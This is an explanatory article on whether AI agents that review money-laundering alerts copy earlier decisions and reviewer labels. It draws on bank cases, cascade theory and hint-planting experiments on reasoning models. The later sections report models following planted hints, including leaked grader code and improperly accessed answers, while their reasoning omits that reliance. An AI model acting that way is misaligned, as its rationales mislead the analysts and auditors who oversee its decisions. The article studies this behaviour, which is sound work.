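# Do AI compliance agents copy earlier alert decisions and reviewer labels?

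## What does a compliance agent see when it reviews an alert?

By law, banks must watch their customers' accounts for signs of money laundering, report what looks suspicious, and refuse to deal with people and companies under sanctions. Software does most of the watching. A monitoring system checks transactions against rules, and a screening system checks names against sanctions lists. A match produces an alert, which is a notice that a transaction or customer may need investigation. A reviewer then investigates the alert and records a disposition, usually a decision to close or escalate it.

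Banks and their software suppliers have begun to give part of this reviewing to AI agents. An agent is a large language model connected to tools, so that it can fetch records, run searches and write text over many steps. It works from a case file, which is everything it receives or can retrieve about the alert. The file often includes an earlier conclusion about the customer, such as an old decision, an analyst's comment or a score. An upstream label is any such conclusion that is already in the file when the agent starts. The agent may weigh the label sensibly, or it may copy the label and then write reasons that read as if it had reviewed the case afresh.

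### From the rule to the report

Suppose a small company imports ceramic tableware and sells it to market traders, many of whom pay in cash. Over 15 days it makes nine cash deposits, never more than one a day, each between $7,000 and $10,000 and totalling $76,500. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a US bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in one business day, so none of these deposits requires one. Splitting cash to avoid the report is an offence called structuring, and monitoring rules look for it. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the manual for US bank examiners from the banking supervisors' joint council (FFIEC), gives sample filters for cash transactions of $7,000 to $10,000 and for sums of around $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. The importer's deposits fit the first filter, so an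 alert opens.

Larger banks usually split the review into levels. A first-level analyst briefly checks the customer's profile and recent activity, then either closes the alert or passes it on with a comment. In the importer's case, the analyst writes "consistent with business" and recommends closing the alert, but the bank wants a second review because this is the customer's fourth alert. A second-level reviewer investigates further and writes up a conclusion. If that reviewer thinks the activity is suspicious, the findings typically go to a person or committee that decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government.

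Whether a bank must file a suspicious activity report depends on what it knows or has reason to suspect. A transaction of $5,000 or more qualifies if, for example, it seems designed to evade the reporting rules, or if the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation for it. The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, this period starts when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when a monitoring rule triggers an alert.

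Most alerts never get that far, because rules match patterns of payments without checking their purpose. An inheritance or a house sale looks abnormal on an account that normally receives a salary. A shop that banks its takings every other day can look like a launderer who splits cash. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, stated jointly with the banking supervisors that a bank does not have to file just because a customer makes deposits near $10,000. The bank also needs some reason to think the customer is trying to avoid the threshold.

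Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alerts when few accounts are breaking the law. Suppose a bank has 20,000 small-business accounts and 40 of them are structuring cash. A rule that catches 30 of the 40 and wrongly flags only 3% of the honest accounts will produce about 630 alerts, of which about 600 are false. The bank could tighten the rule, but it would then miss some of the 30. FFIEC gives the example of a filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000 and so misses customers who stay just under it. Banks review many false alerts to avoid missing such customers, which is much of the reason they want agents to do the reviewing.

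### Why closures carry a reason

US law does not require a bank to record why it closed an alert without filing a suspicious activity report. FinCEN said so explicitly in answers published on 9 October 2025, and added that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to keep a record. Older guidance encouraged banks to document their reasons. The examiners' manual still advises banks to record the specific reason for not filing, but a banner above the text now refers examiners to FinCEN's answers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, attributes the earlier encouragement to the needs of internal review and audit.

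Auditors and quality checkers still sample closed alerts, and examiners may read individual decisions to test whether the bank's process works. The next person to review the same customer also wants to know what happened last time.

The European Union will require more from 10 July 2027, when its new anti-money-laundering regulation takes effect, according to International Banker's *One Rulebook, One Supervisor* (2026). Under the regulation's *Article 77 Record retention* (2024), a bank must record its assessment of possibly suspicious activity, including the information and circumstances it considered and the result, whether or not it files a report. It must keep that record for five years after the customer relationship ends.

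A record can satisfy the American answer with a closure code and one line, leaving out almost all the evidence behind the decision, whereas one that satisfies Article 77 should let a later reviewer see what the earlier one looked at. The importer's three old alerts are of the first kind, each containing only a date and the words "closed, false positive".

Regulators have also started to address the automatic closure of alerts. AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, published final guidelines on monitoring on 2 December 2026, as Abbott Pugh (2026) reported in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026), the June draft limited automatic closure to cases in which automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk. The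 draft also expected banks to be able to explain to supervisors what their AI tools do and produce. US supervisors, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk.

### How an agent works the file

The bank's permissions determine what an agent may do with an alert. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording those permissions, and one of its two worked examples is an agent that reviews money-laundering alerts. The agent may read case data, query the transaction history, retrieve the bank's policies and its guidance on known laundering patterns, draft a narrative and recommend a disposition. It may not close a case, file a report, notify the customer, freeze an account or contact a third party. A human analyst approves every disposition.

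The example is a design in a working draft, and other agents have more freedom. The same paper describes a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts itself, with a documented rationale, and escalates the difficult ones, so the score partly determines which alerts no human reviews.

An agent with the alert-review agent's permissions would handle the importer's case roughly as follows. It opens the alert and reads the rule that fired, the dates and amounts, and a risk score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the riskiest. It queries a year of transactions and fetches the customer profile, which includes the company's estimate at account opening that it would deposit about $40,000 in cash a month. It retrieves the alert history and finds the three closures, then reads the first-level note and looks up the bank's guidance on structuring. Finally, it recommends a disposition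 and writes a rationale, the justification that the bank files with the disposition.

Suppose the rationale reads: "The customer imports goods for sale to market traders, who commonly pay in cash. Deposits are consistent with this activity. Recommend closure." The first sentence is true and the second is arguable, but neither addresses why the importer deposited almost twice its expected monthly cash in half a month. A busy season might explain it. The rationale also doesn't mention the score, the old closures or the note, though its second sentence closely resembles the note. Hsu and colleagues' one hard condition for drafting is that the narrative contain no fabricated facts. This rationale would probably meet that condition, because it omits facts but doesn't invent any.

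A human investigator might call the importer and ask for sales invoices. The agent is barred from outside contact, so its only evidence is the bank's records. An earlier reviewer who made that call may know something the agent has no other way to learn.

Human approval does not remove the problem either. Hsu and colleagues count an agent as working under human approval only if the logs show real review, with analysts taking time, editing and sometimes refusing. Where analysts click through, the paper classes the agent with those that handle the whole task and call for help only when uncertain. If the agent has copied the first-level note and the analyst approves by habit, the outcome comes from that note.

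Descriptions of actual systems confirm that labels reach the model. A buyer's guide from the vendor Unit21, *AI Agents for AML Reviews*, lists transaction details, account information and any prior alerts as an agent's inputs, with customer-identity records as possible additions. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts suspicious activity reports using transaction records, account data and "risk signals". Machine-learning models in that system rank the likely types of crime and attach confidence scores, and a planning agent uses the ranking to choose which specialist agents to run. So a conclusion can come from another part of the same system and affect which evidence is collected.

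### The three kinds of upstream label

| Upstream label | Who or what produced it | Where it appears in the file | In the importer's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior disposition | The analyst or agent who decided an earlier alert on the same customer | The alert history, which the agent often has to retrieve | Three alerts, each "closed, false positive" |
| First-level opinion | The analyst or agent who looked at the present alert first | A free-text note or a recommendation field on the open case | "Consistent with business" |
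| Risk score | A statistical model or a set of scoring rules | A number in the alert's header or the customer profile | 0.2 |

A prior disposition concerns other transactions, perhaps from a year ago, while a first-level opinion concerns the deposits under review. A risk score may describe the alert or the customer as a whole, and the file does not always make clear which.

The score, the old closures and the first-level analyst's note are also less independent than they look. The analyst probably saw the score and the closures before writing the note, and banks may train a scoring model on past dispositions. If all three agree, they could reflect three separate judgements or one judgement repeated. How much each is worth as evidence depends on how often such labels are right and how they were produced.

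Labels can also push an agent towards suspicion. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype built with a Danish fintech firm and run on sales of digital collectibles. In the printed case text, the investigating agent describes repeated back-and-forth trades of about $60 to $65 between two wallets, then gives an overall risk score of 70 and calls it moderate to high. The text includes both the score and evidence that supports it, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the agent would have judged the trades the same way had the score been 10.

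### Anchoring and justified reliance

An agent can reasonably give weight to an earlier reviewer's label, since that reviewer may have seen invoices or spoken to the customer, and ignoring this would make the new review worse. Anchoring means being moved by an earlier conclusion more than its value as evidence justifies, so whether relying on a closure counts as anchoring depends on the evidence behind it. If the importer's first old alert had come with a note that the analyst had matched a season's deposits to sales receipts, the agent would have good reason to lean towards closing the new one, though it would still have to ask why cash has risen so far above the estimate. Three bare closure codes give it much less reason to do so, and an agent that closes the alert because of them, ignoring the $40,000 estimate, is anchored.

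This makes it easy to run together three questions that need different evidence.

- Did the label change the decision? The rationale cannot settle this. Somebody has to compare what the agent decides with the label and without it, or with the label reversed, which is the idea behind experiments that plant a hint in a model's input.
- Does the rationale give the label as a reason? Here the text itself is the evidence, provided the reader already knows that the label had an effect.
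- Was the decision right? That depends on the importer's cash, whatever the agent read or wrote.

An agent that copies earlier decisions may or may not say so, and it may be right or wrong. It may copy "closed, false positive" without saying so and be right, since most alerts are false and a label that favours closure is usually correct. A bank that checks only accuracy would then see nothing wrong until an unusual case arrived. An agent may also say that it relied on earlier closures and be wrong, but then the analyst who approves the disposition at least has a chance to object.

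Banks have the most trouble establishing whether a decision was right. They have no duty to determine whether a crime took place. The FFIEC manual describes that as the job of law enforcement and calls the decision to file an inherently subjective judgement. Filing a report does not reliably settle the question either. Axelsen and colleagues cite Danish figures for 2023 in which fewer than half of more than 80,000 reports received any follow-up. Closed alerts get even less follow-up because the bank does not report them to the authorities, and an examiner who samples a few is testing the bank's process, not investigating the customer. The "false positive" labels on the importer's three old alerts record that a reviewer was satisfied, but the bank may never find out whether the reviewer was right.

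## When is an earlier decision good evidence?

A bank can estimate how useful closures are as evidence in general, even if it never learns whether a particular closure was right. To do this, it compares how often its reviewers close alerts that deserved escalation with how often they close alerts that didn't. The further apart these rates are, the stronger the evidence from an earlier closure, and if they are equal, the closure provides no evidence.

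### What one closure is worth

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, 200 of which concern truly suspicious activity. A first reviewer catches 80% of those 200 and correctly closes 95% of the other 9,800. The reviewer closes 9,350 alerts in total, of which 9,310 are harmless and 40 are suspicious. Suspicious alerts make up 2% of all alerts but only 0.43% of the closed ones, so the reviewer's decision to close an alert is some evidence that it is harmless.

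Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows where the drop comes from. It works most simply with odds. Before the review, the odds that an alert is suspicious are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The reviewer closes 20% of suspicious alerts and 95% of harmless ones, so a closure multiplies the odds by 0.20 ÷ 0.95:

1/49 × (0.20 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 1/233

Odds of 1 to 233 are a chance of 1 in 234, which is the same 0.43%.

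An escalation by the same reviewer shifts the odds further, by a factor of 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05), and raises the chance that the alert is suspicious from 2% to about 25%. An agent would be right to take such a label seriously, but if it copied every escalation, it would be wrong about three times in four.

The 1 in 234 figure holds only for a reviewer with those rates. Suppose the reviewer is short of time, closes half the alerts unread, and judges the rest as before. The closed alerts are marked the same way as before, but 120 of the 9,675 are now suspicious, or 1.24%, nearly three times the earlier share.

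### What copying costs

Suppose the bank sends all 9,350 closed alerts to a second reviewer who is as skilled as the first. If the second reviewer judges each alert afresh, they find 32 of the 40 suspicious alerts that the first reviewer missed. If they accept three in four closures without looking at the alert, they find 8.

Judging the reviewers by accuracy would reverse this result. The fresh reviewer also escalates about 466 harmless alerts, and so gets 94.9% of the pile right, while the one who mostly copies gets 98.4% right. A reviewer who copied every closure would score 99.6% and find nothing. A bank that ranked its agents by accuracy on such a pile would therefore prefer the ones that contribute least.

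The 32 is a best case because it assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two people who read the same records will tend to miss the same well-disguised customer. The same is true of an agent that isn't allowed to contact the customer, since it works from those records too. The overlap is likely to be even greater if a bank uses one model at both levels of review.

A reviewer can give weight to an earlier closure without copying it. When the fresh reviewer finds something wrong with a closed alert, the chance that it really is suspicious is about 6%, compared with 25% when the first reviewer finds something wrong with a new one. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence before overturning a closure. The reviewer is anchoring if they require more evidence than the closure justifies.

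### Counting one judgement five times

Repeat alerts make it harder to judge how much evidence earlier decisions provide. Suppose a customer triggers the same rule five times for the same pattern of deposits, and reviewers close all five alerts. How reassuring those closures are depends on how the later reviewers reached their decisions.

| What lies behind the closures | Chance that the activity is suspicious |
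|---|---|
| One closure | 1 in 234 |
| Two independent closures | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Five independent closures | about 1 in 118,000 |
| Five closures, with each later reviewer copying three times in four | about 1 in 540 |
| Five closures, the last four all copies | 1 in 234 |

A reader who treats four copies as four fresh judgements counts the same evidence more than once, which here produces an error of a factor of about 500. Even when reviewers copy only three times in four, five closures are worth less than two independent ones. A file with five closures looks the same however much the reviewers copied, unless the bank uses blind-first review, in which each reviewer records a decision before seeing any upstream label.

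An agent can make the same mistake in the other direction by treating repeated alerts as independent evidence. A ceramics importer whose customers pay in cash will trigger a cash rule every busy season for the same innocent reason. Four of these alerts are therefore much weaker evidence of structuring than four unrelated alerts would be.

### How reasonable reviewers end up in a cascade

Economists have studied how people can end up copying earlier decisions even when nobody is careless. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, described people who decide one after another and can see earlier choices. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their private information. Abhijit Banerjee published a related model the same year and called the result herding.

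*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), explains the idea with three people choosing whether to adopt something. Adopting is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person has a private clue that is right more often than not. Ann follows her clue and adopts. Bob can work out what her clue was. If his agrees, he adopts too. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. If Bob adopts, Carol sees two adoptions. Ann's clue certainly favoured adopting and Bob's probably did, so Carol should adopt even if her own clue points the other way. The next person therefore learns nothing about Carol's clue from her choice, and everyone after Carol is in the same position she was.

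When each clue is right 80% of the time, this process settles on the wrong choice one time in seven, compared with one time in five for a person acting alone. The group would do much better by sharing the clues themselves, because the error rate then shrinks towards zero as more people join. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite field evidence from medicine, where patients turned down good donor kidneys because others ahead of them in the queue had done so.

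A cascade can start even sooner at the invented bank than in Carol's case, because most of the bank's alerts are harmless. Suppose every reviewer escalates when the chance of suspicion is at least 1 in 10. The first reviewer finds nothing and closes the alert. The second finds something troubling, but the earlier closure brings the chance down to about 6%, so the second reviewer closes it too. The second reviewer would also have closed it after finding nothing, so the second closure adds no information. A third reviewer who knows this is in the same position as the second. Real evidence comes in degrees, so a sufficiently alarming finding would still lead to escalation, but ordinary doubts would not.

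The outcome changes if the second reviewer writes the troubling finding into the file. A third reviewer who independently finds something troubling can then combine the two findings with the original closure, and the chance is about 52%. The bank escalates, with the same staff and evidence. This is a practical reason to record what a reviewer saw, as the EU will require from 2027, rather than only a closure code.

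Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that cascades are fragile. The people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, so a small amount of new information can break it. Reviewers who count copied decisions as independent evidence lose that protection. With five closures on file, a reviewer who knows that only the first was independent should escalate on evidence about 26 times as likely to come from a suspicious customer as from an honest one. A reviewer who treats all five as independent would need evidence about 13,000 times as likely, which bank records will rarely provide.

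The theory doesn't fit alerts perfectly. Ann, Bob and Carol are all answering the same question, and its answer doesn't change. But each new alert involves new transactions, and a customer who was honest last year may not be now.

### What the word "closed" can hide

Analysts sometimes close alerts because they lack time to investigate them. Rabobank's California subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to obstruct its regulator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), during parts of 2011 the bank had three analysts for about 2,300 alerts a month, or roughly 35 per analyst per working day. The manager in charge told staff to clear alerts at a daily rate that he knew was too fast for adequate investigation. A closure made at that speed changes the odds that the activity was suspicious very little.

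A closure can also stop being good evidence when the facts behind it change. Managers at the same bank told staff that customers on its "Verified List" needed no further review, even if their activity had changed since the bank verified it. They also told staff to add accounts aggressively, and the list grew from fewer than ten customers before late 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012. High-risk customers, including one of the biggest depositors at the bank's branch in Calexico, on the Mexican border, went on to make at least $100 million in suspicious transactions without the bank reporting them or closing the accounts in good time.

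This is the clearest documented example of a bank carrying an old conclusion forward. The staff were human and were following instructions, so it cannot show whether a reviewer free to judge would have done the same. The bank kept its old "verified" labels but let some old suspicions lapse. Between 2004 and 2009 it filed reports on one business customer in Tecate for structuring. From about 2010 to August 2012 it filed none, although people kept withdrawing the customer's cash, often $9,500 at a time and several times a day.

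The earlier closure may also have concerned different activity. Suppose a transfer to a supplier in a new country triggered the first of the importer's old alerts, and the second was a duplicate of the first. Both closures could be correct, but neither would be evidence about nine cash deposits just under $10,000. An agent that reads only "closed, false positive" cannot tell whether the old alerts involved similar activity.

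An approval can also be passed on without its conditions. In 2020 New York's financial regulator fined Deutsche Bank $150 million, partly over its accounts for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that the bank agreed to the facts in the order. The law firm Willkie's *Deutsche Bank settles AML failings with New York state regulators* (2020) reports that the bank had not implemented conditions set by its own reputational risk committee. If a file records such an approval without the conditions, the next reviewer sees a stronger endorsement than the committee gave.

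### Nineteen investigations of one gold dealer

The fullest public account of repeated alerts on a single customer is an English case, *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc*. Cockerill (2021) explains there why she fined NatWest £264.8 million over its monitoring of Fowler Oldfield, a company that bought and sold gold. When the account opened in 2011, the bank expected turnover of about £15 million a year and was to handle no cash. Over five years the company deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash.

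Large amounts of cash began arriving in November 2013, with about £149,000 that month, and reached £2.35 million a month by the following June. In December 2013, after two exercises to clean up customer data, the company's risk rating fell from high to low. One of the exercises had wrongly changed its recorded trade from precious metals to the wholesale of metals and ores. The bank could never say for certain how the downgrade happened. It raised the rating to medium in April 2014 and back to high only in March 2016. The rating was therefore wrong for more than two years, and for the first four months it was not based on anyone's review of this customer.

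Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff raised 11 internal reports about the account and the monitoring system produced 10 alerts. The records of 19 investigations from this period contain no assessment of whether the company's explanation for its new flow of cash was believable. The investigators had no access to the customer's risk rating and did not ask for it. They worked in a new office with inexperienced staff, many of whom prioritized closing alerts within 30 days over investigating them thoroughly.

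Cockerill lists among the failings that investigators decided each new investigation without considering what the earlier ones added up to. She adds that clearing the alerts made future alerts less likely, because the monitoring software adjusted itself to past results. A reviewer could therefore count the old closures twice without being able to tell from the file, because a quiet month on the account would look like fresh reassurance when it was partly caused by those closures.

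Many of the closures may also have depended on one person's explanations. Cockerill describes investigators relying too heavily on what they were told by the relationship manager, the employee who looked after the company's account. The head of one cash centre, a highly experienced employee, reported the deposits as the most suspicious activity he had seen. The manager who received his report decided that the file already contained sufficient explanations. At another centre, staff had noticed that the banknotes smelled musty, as if from long storage. New information of this kind should have broken the cascade but did not.

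NatWest later changed its training to stress that staff should decide independently and not rely on earlier decisions not to report a customer. It also began requiring staff to escalate repeated decisions of that kind on the same account. The bank evidently thought that reliance on old decisions was part of the problem. But the judge said much more about investigators accepting the relationship manager's explanations than about their accepting each other's closures, so the case is evidence that copying happened but doesn't show how common it was.

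### People copy suggested labels

A controlled experiment can measure copying more directly, and the best evidence of this kind comes from outside banking. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations. The main set of excerpts was about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested, either as a line of text or already highlighted in the form.

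Only 8% of the labels GPT-4 suggested for the excerpts were applied by all five unaided workers. When the suggestions were already highlighted, all five workers applied 38%. The share applied by at least three of the five rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident in their answers. The number of excerpts labeled with one theme, that people based their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19 out of 200.

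If five analysts agreed that often on an alert, a bank would probably take it as strong confirmation, but in this study much of the agreement came from one model's suggestions. Those suggestions may still have helped by reminding workers of themes they had overlooked, and the task was too subjective to have a correct answer to check against. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists may behave differently from crowdworkers, and a compliance analyst who answers for a decision may well be harder to influence.

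The experiment also shows that such labels can inflate the score of the model that suggested them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A bank would risk the same inflation if it scored its agent against the decisions of analysts who had read the agent's recommendations.

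## How do experiments detect a hint that a model used but did not mention?

An agent's rationales alone will not show how often it copies, so researchers who study language models plant an answer, called a hint, in the input and check whether the model's answer changes to match it. They then read what the model wrote to see whether it mentions the hint. The main experiments use exam questions, not compliance cases, so they are evidence about language models in general.

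### Asking the same question twice

The method has four steps.

1. Ask the model a question with no hint and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, this time with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted one.
4. Read the model's text in those cases and check whether it gives the hint as a reason.

Experiments usually look for a mention of the hint in the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is what a model writes while working towards an answer. In an example from research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a multiple-choice question. After the researchers added made-up data about the question that gave C as the answer, the model chose C. Its reasoning trace did not mention relying on the added data.

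The first three steps show whether the hint changed the answer, and the fourth shows whether a reader would learn this from the text. None of these steps requires knowing the correct answer, which suits alert review, where a bank may never learn it.

The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which added hints to the prompts for a set of hard reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the position of the answer in the worked examples followed a pattern. In others, the user suggested an answer. The models' answers shifted toward the pattern or suggestion, but their explanations did not mention it.

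Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the idea to reasoning models, which produce a long reasoning trace before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, and GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. Later researchers have mostly kept their measure, the acknowledgment rate. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) defines it as the fraction of hint-influenced answers whose explanation explicitly credits the hint.

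### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, because models often answer the same question differently on a second try. The hint didn't cause those switches, so the model has no reason to mention it, and counting them makes the acknowledgment rate too low.

Chen and colleagues' correction uses a model's switches to unhinted answers to estimate how often it would switch to the hinted answer by chance. On a question with four options, two are neither the model's original answer nor the hinted one. A model that changes its answer at random should choose the hinted option about as often as each of those two.

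Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions on which the model's answer without the hint differs from the hinted option. With the hint added, 300 answers change to the hinted option, 40 change to one of the other two options, and 660 stay the same. Those 40 changes average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 300 changes to the hinted option were probably due to chance too. The remaining 280 give a following rate of 28%.

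Now suppose that 84 of the texts give the hint as a reason. The corrected acknowledgment rate is:

84 ÷ (300 − 40/2) = 84 ÷ 280 = 30%

With *n* options, the 40 is divided by *n* − 2 instead of 2. The other 196 cases, 19.6% of all the questions, are unacknowledged following, in which the answer follows the hint but the text does not say so. This percentage is often the most useful of the three figures, because an agent that rarely follows hints can do little harm even with a very low acknowledgment rate.

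The correction assumes that random answer changes are spread evenly over the options, but they often aren't. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions without a hint. It got 52 wrong. When they asked those 52 again, still without a hint, it got 16 right. If a hint had pointed to the right answers, a researcher could have counted all 16 as cases where the model followed the hint.

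The effect can be large. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, then sees each one again with a hint pointing to the right answer. It switches to the hinted answer on 60 questions and to a different answer on 6, and it acknowledges the hint in 20 texts. The formula subtracts 3 switches as luck and gives an acknowledgment rate of 20 ÷ 57, or 35%. But if the model would have got 15 right on a second try without the hint, only 45 switches were due to the hint, and the rate is 44%.

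Researchers test whether a model used a hint by choosing problems where it is unlikely to reach the hinted answer without the hint. METR's team adapted hard maths problems from competitions and existing test sets so that every answer was a whole number, which makes a lucky guess very unlikely. For each model, the team kept only the problems it had failed ten times in a row. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly on its own, with hints that suggest a wrong answer. A model that switches from its correct answer to that exact wrong one has almost certainly followed the hint.

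Chen and colleagues' formula would not work on an alert with only two possible dispositions. If the model answers "escalate" without the label and the label points to "close", there is no third option from which to estimate how often the answer changes by chance, and the formula divides by zero. A bank would instead have to run the alert without the label several times and count how often the disposition changes.

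### Six kinds of hint

Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, three of which resemble something in a case file.

| Hint | What the model receives | Nearest item in a case file |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | An answer that it supposedly gave to the same question before | Prior disposition |
| Opinion | A remark that a Stanford professor, or the user, favours one option | First-level analyst's note |
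| Metadata | A data field beside the question that contains an answer | Status flag or risk score |
| Visual pattern | A symbol beside one option, after worked examples in which it marked the answer | None |
| Grader code | A piece of scoring code that accepts only one answer | None |
| Unauthorized access | A message that the model has gained improper access to the answer | None |

These hints only loosely match what is in a case file. The earlier-answer hint is the model's own reply to the same question, whereas the ceramics importer's three old closures concern other alerts, and other reviewers probably made them. The match is closer if the bank's agent closed the old alerts itself. In Chen and colleagues' version, the follow-up message also includes a request not to anchor on the previous response, while a case file has no such warning.

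Following an analyst's note can be reasonable, because the analyst may know something the model does not, for example from calling the customer. A model that follows the professor's opinion is only deferring, since the professor has no extra information. The analyst's note also usually includes a reason, such as "consistent with business", which an agent can repeat as if it had found the reason itself.

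A field reading "closed, false positive" is much like the metadata hint, except that it gives the answer for an earlier alert. A risk score, such as the importer's 0.2, is less like the hint because it does not name a disposition, so the agent still has to decide what the score implies.

An answer inside an exam question is out of place, so a model might ignore it or use it without comment. A label in a case file is there for the reviewer to read, so agents could follow labels more often than these experiments suggest and also mention them more freely.

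### What the first large tests found

Chen and colleagues found that when the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, averaged over the different kinds of hint. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

According to Anthropic, the traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. In relative terms, Claude's rate was 44% lower on GPQA than on MMLU, and R1's was 32% lower. As *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by Zaman and Srivastava argues, an omission does not by itself make the rest of an explanation false. But because of these omissions, a reader of the traces would usually have missed the hint's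 part in the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested similar hints on a broader set than the earlier two models. It used 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the study did not correct for chance.

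Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are about the same size, but they acknowledged 81.0% and 56.3% of the hints they followed. A bank therefore can't use a model's general reputation to infer how often an agent built on it acknowledges hints.

The kind of hint also mattered. The table leaves out the visual pattern, which changed very few answers. Its last column is calculated from Young's counts, with 5,976 runs for each hint.

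| Hint | Answers that moved to the hint | Acknowledgment rate | Moved without acknowledgment, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 7% |
| Expert opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 16% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 8% |
| Grader code | 2,829 | 77.7% | 11% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 11% |

The three hints that resemble case-file labels have the three lowest acknowledgment rates. When models followed these hints, they acknowledged them 57% of the time overall, compared with 79% for the other two. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer, but not to admit deference to an authority or to an earlier commitment. If so, ordinary labels are the most likely to go unmentioned, because using them is not improper.

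Earlier answers had the lowest acknowledgment rate, but the models seldom followed them. Expert opinion changed about one answer in six without being mentioned, more than earlier answers did. If alert review is at all similar, the analyst's note deserves at least as much attention as the old closures.

These rates are for reasoning traces. Young also found that visible answers mentioned hints much less often than the traces did, and what a bank files is closer to the visible answer.

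### Do newer models still follow hints?

For a while, this method seemed to have stopped being useful. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing how it tested the model. It wrote that the model used clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models had, and in some settings "essentially not at all". That autumn, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the company wrote that its hint-based tests no longer gave meaningful results.

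However, a 2026 replication at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that all thirty models it tested still followed hints. It used Chen and colleagues' six hints on ten Claude models, ten GPT models from OpenAI, four Gemini models from Google and six open-weight models. The newer Claude models followed hints less often than the older ones in the 2025 paper, so Anthropic was right about the decline, but the rates were still far from zero. The researcher credited Fabien Roger, an Anthropic employee and one of Chen's co-authors, with pointing out the mistake.

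A tester who tried only the user's opinion as a hint would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not follow wrong hints. The model almost never followed a wrong answer suggested by the user, but it followed one marked by the visual pattern on 24% of questions, and it followed leaked grader code more often than any other wrong hint.

Newer models did not always do better. Among Claude models, the recent Claude Fable 5 followed wrong hints most often. OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, but the newer GPT-5.6 models rarely did, and they followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates.

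Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), reached a similar result with a different method. Dhoot tested 11 models on 60 questions that each model could usually answer, adding a metadata field that named a wrong answer. Dhoot also measured how often each model chose that wrong answer without the hint, and subtracted this baseline. The rate of following the hint without acknowledging it was 38 percentage points above the baseline for GPT-5.5 but only 3 points above for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

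How often a model followed the hint was a poor predictor of how often it failed to mention it. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hint most often and acknowledged it at a middling rate, while GPT-5.5 followed it only moderately often and was the least likely to acknowledge it. A bank that measured only one of these rates could pick the wrong model.

Dhoot also tested hints that the model had to work out, for instance by doing arithmetic on letters. With these hints, every model's rate of following the hint without acknowledging it fell to within 5 points of the baseline. A field reading "closed, false positive" doesn't have to be worked out, so it belongs with the simple hints.

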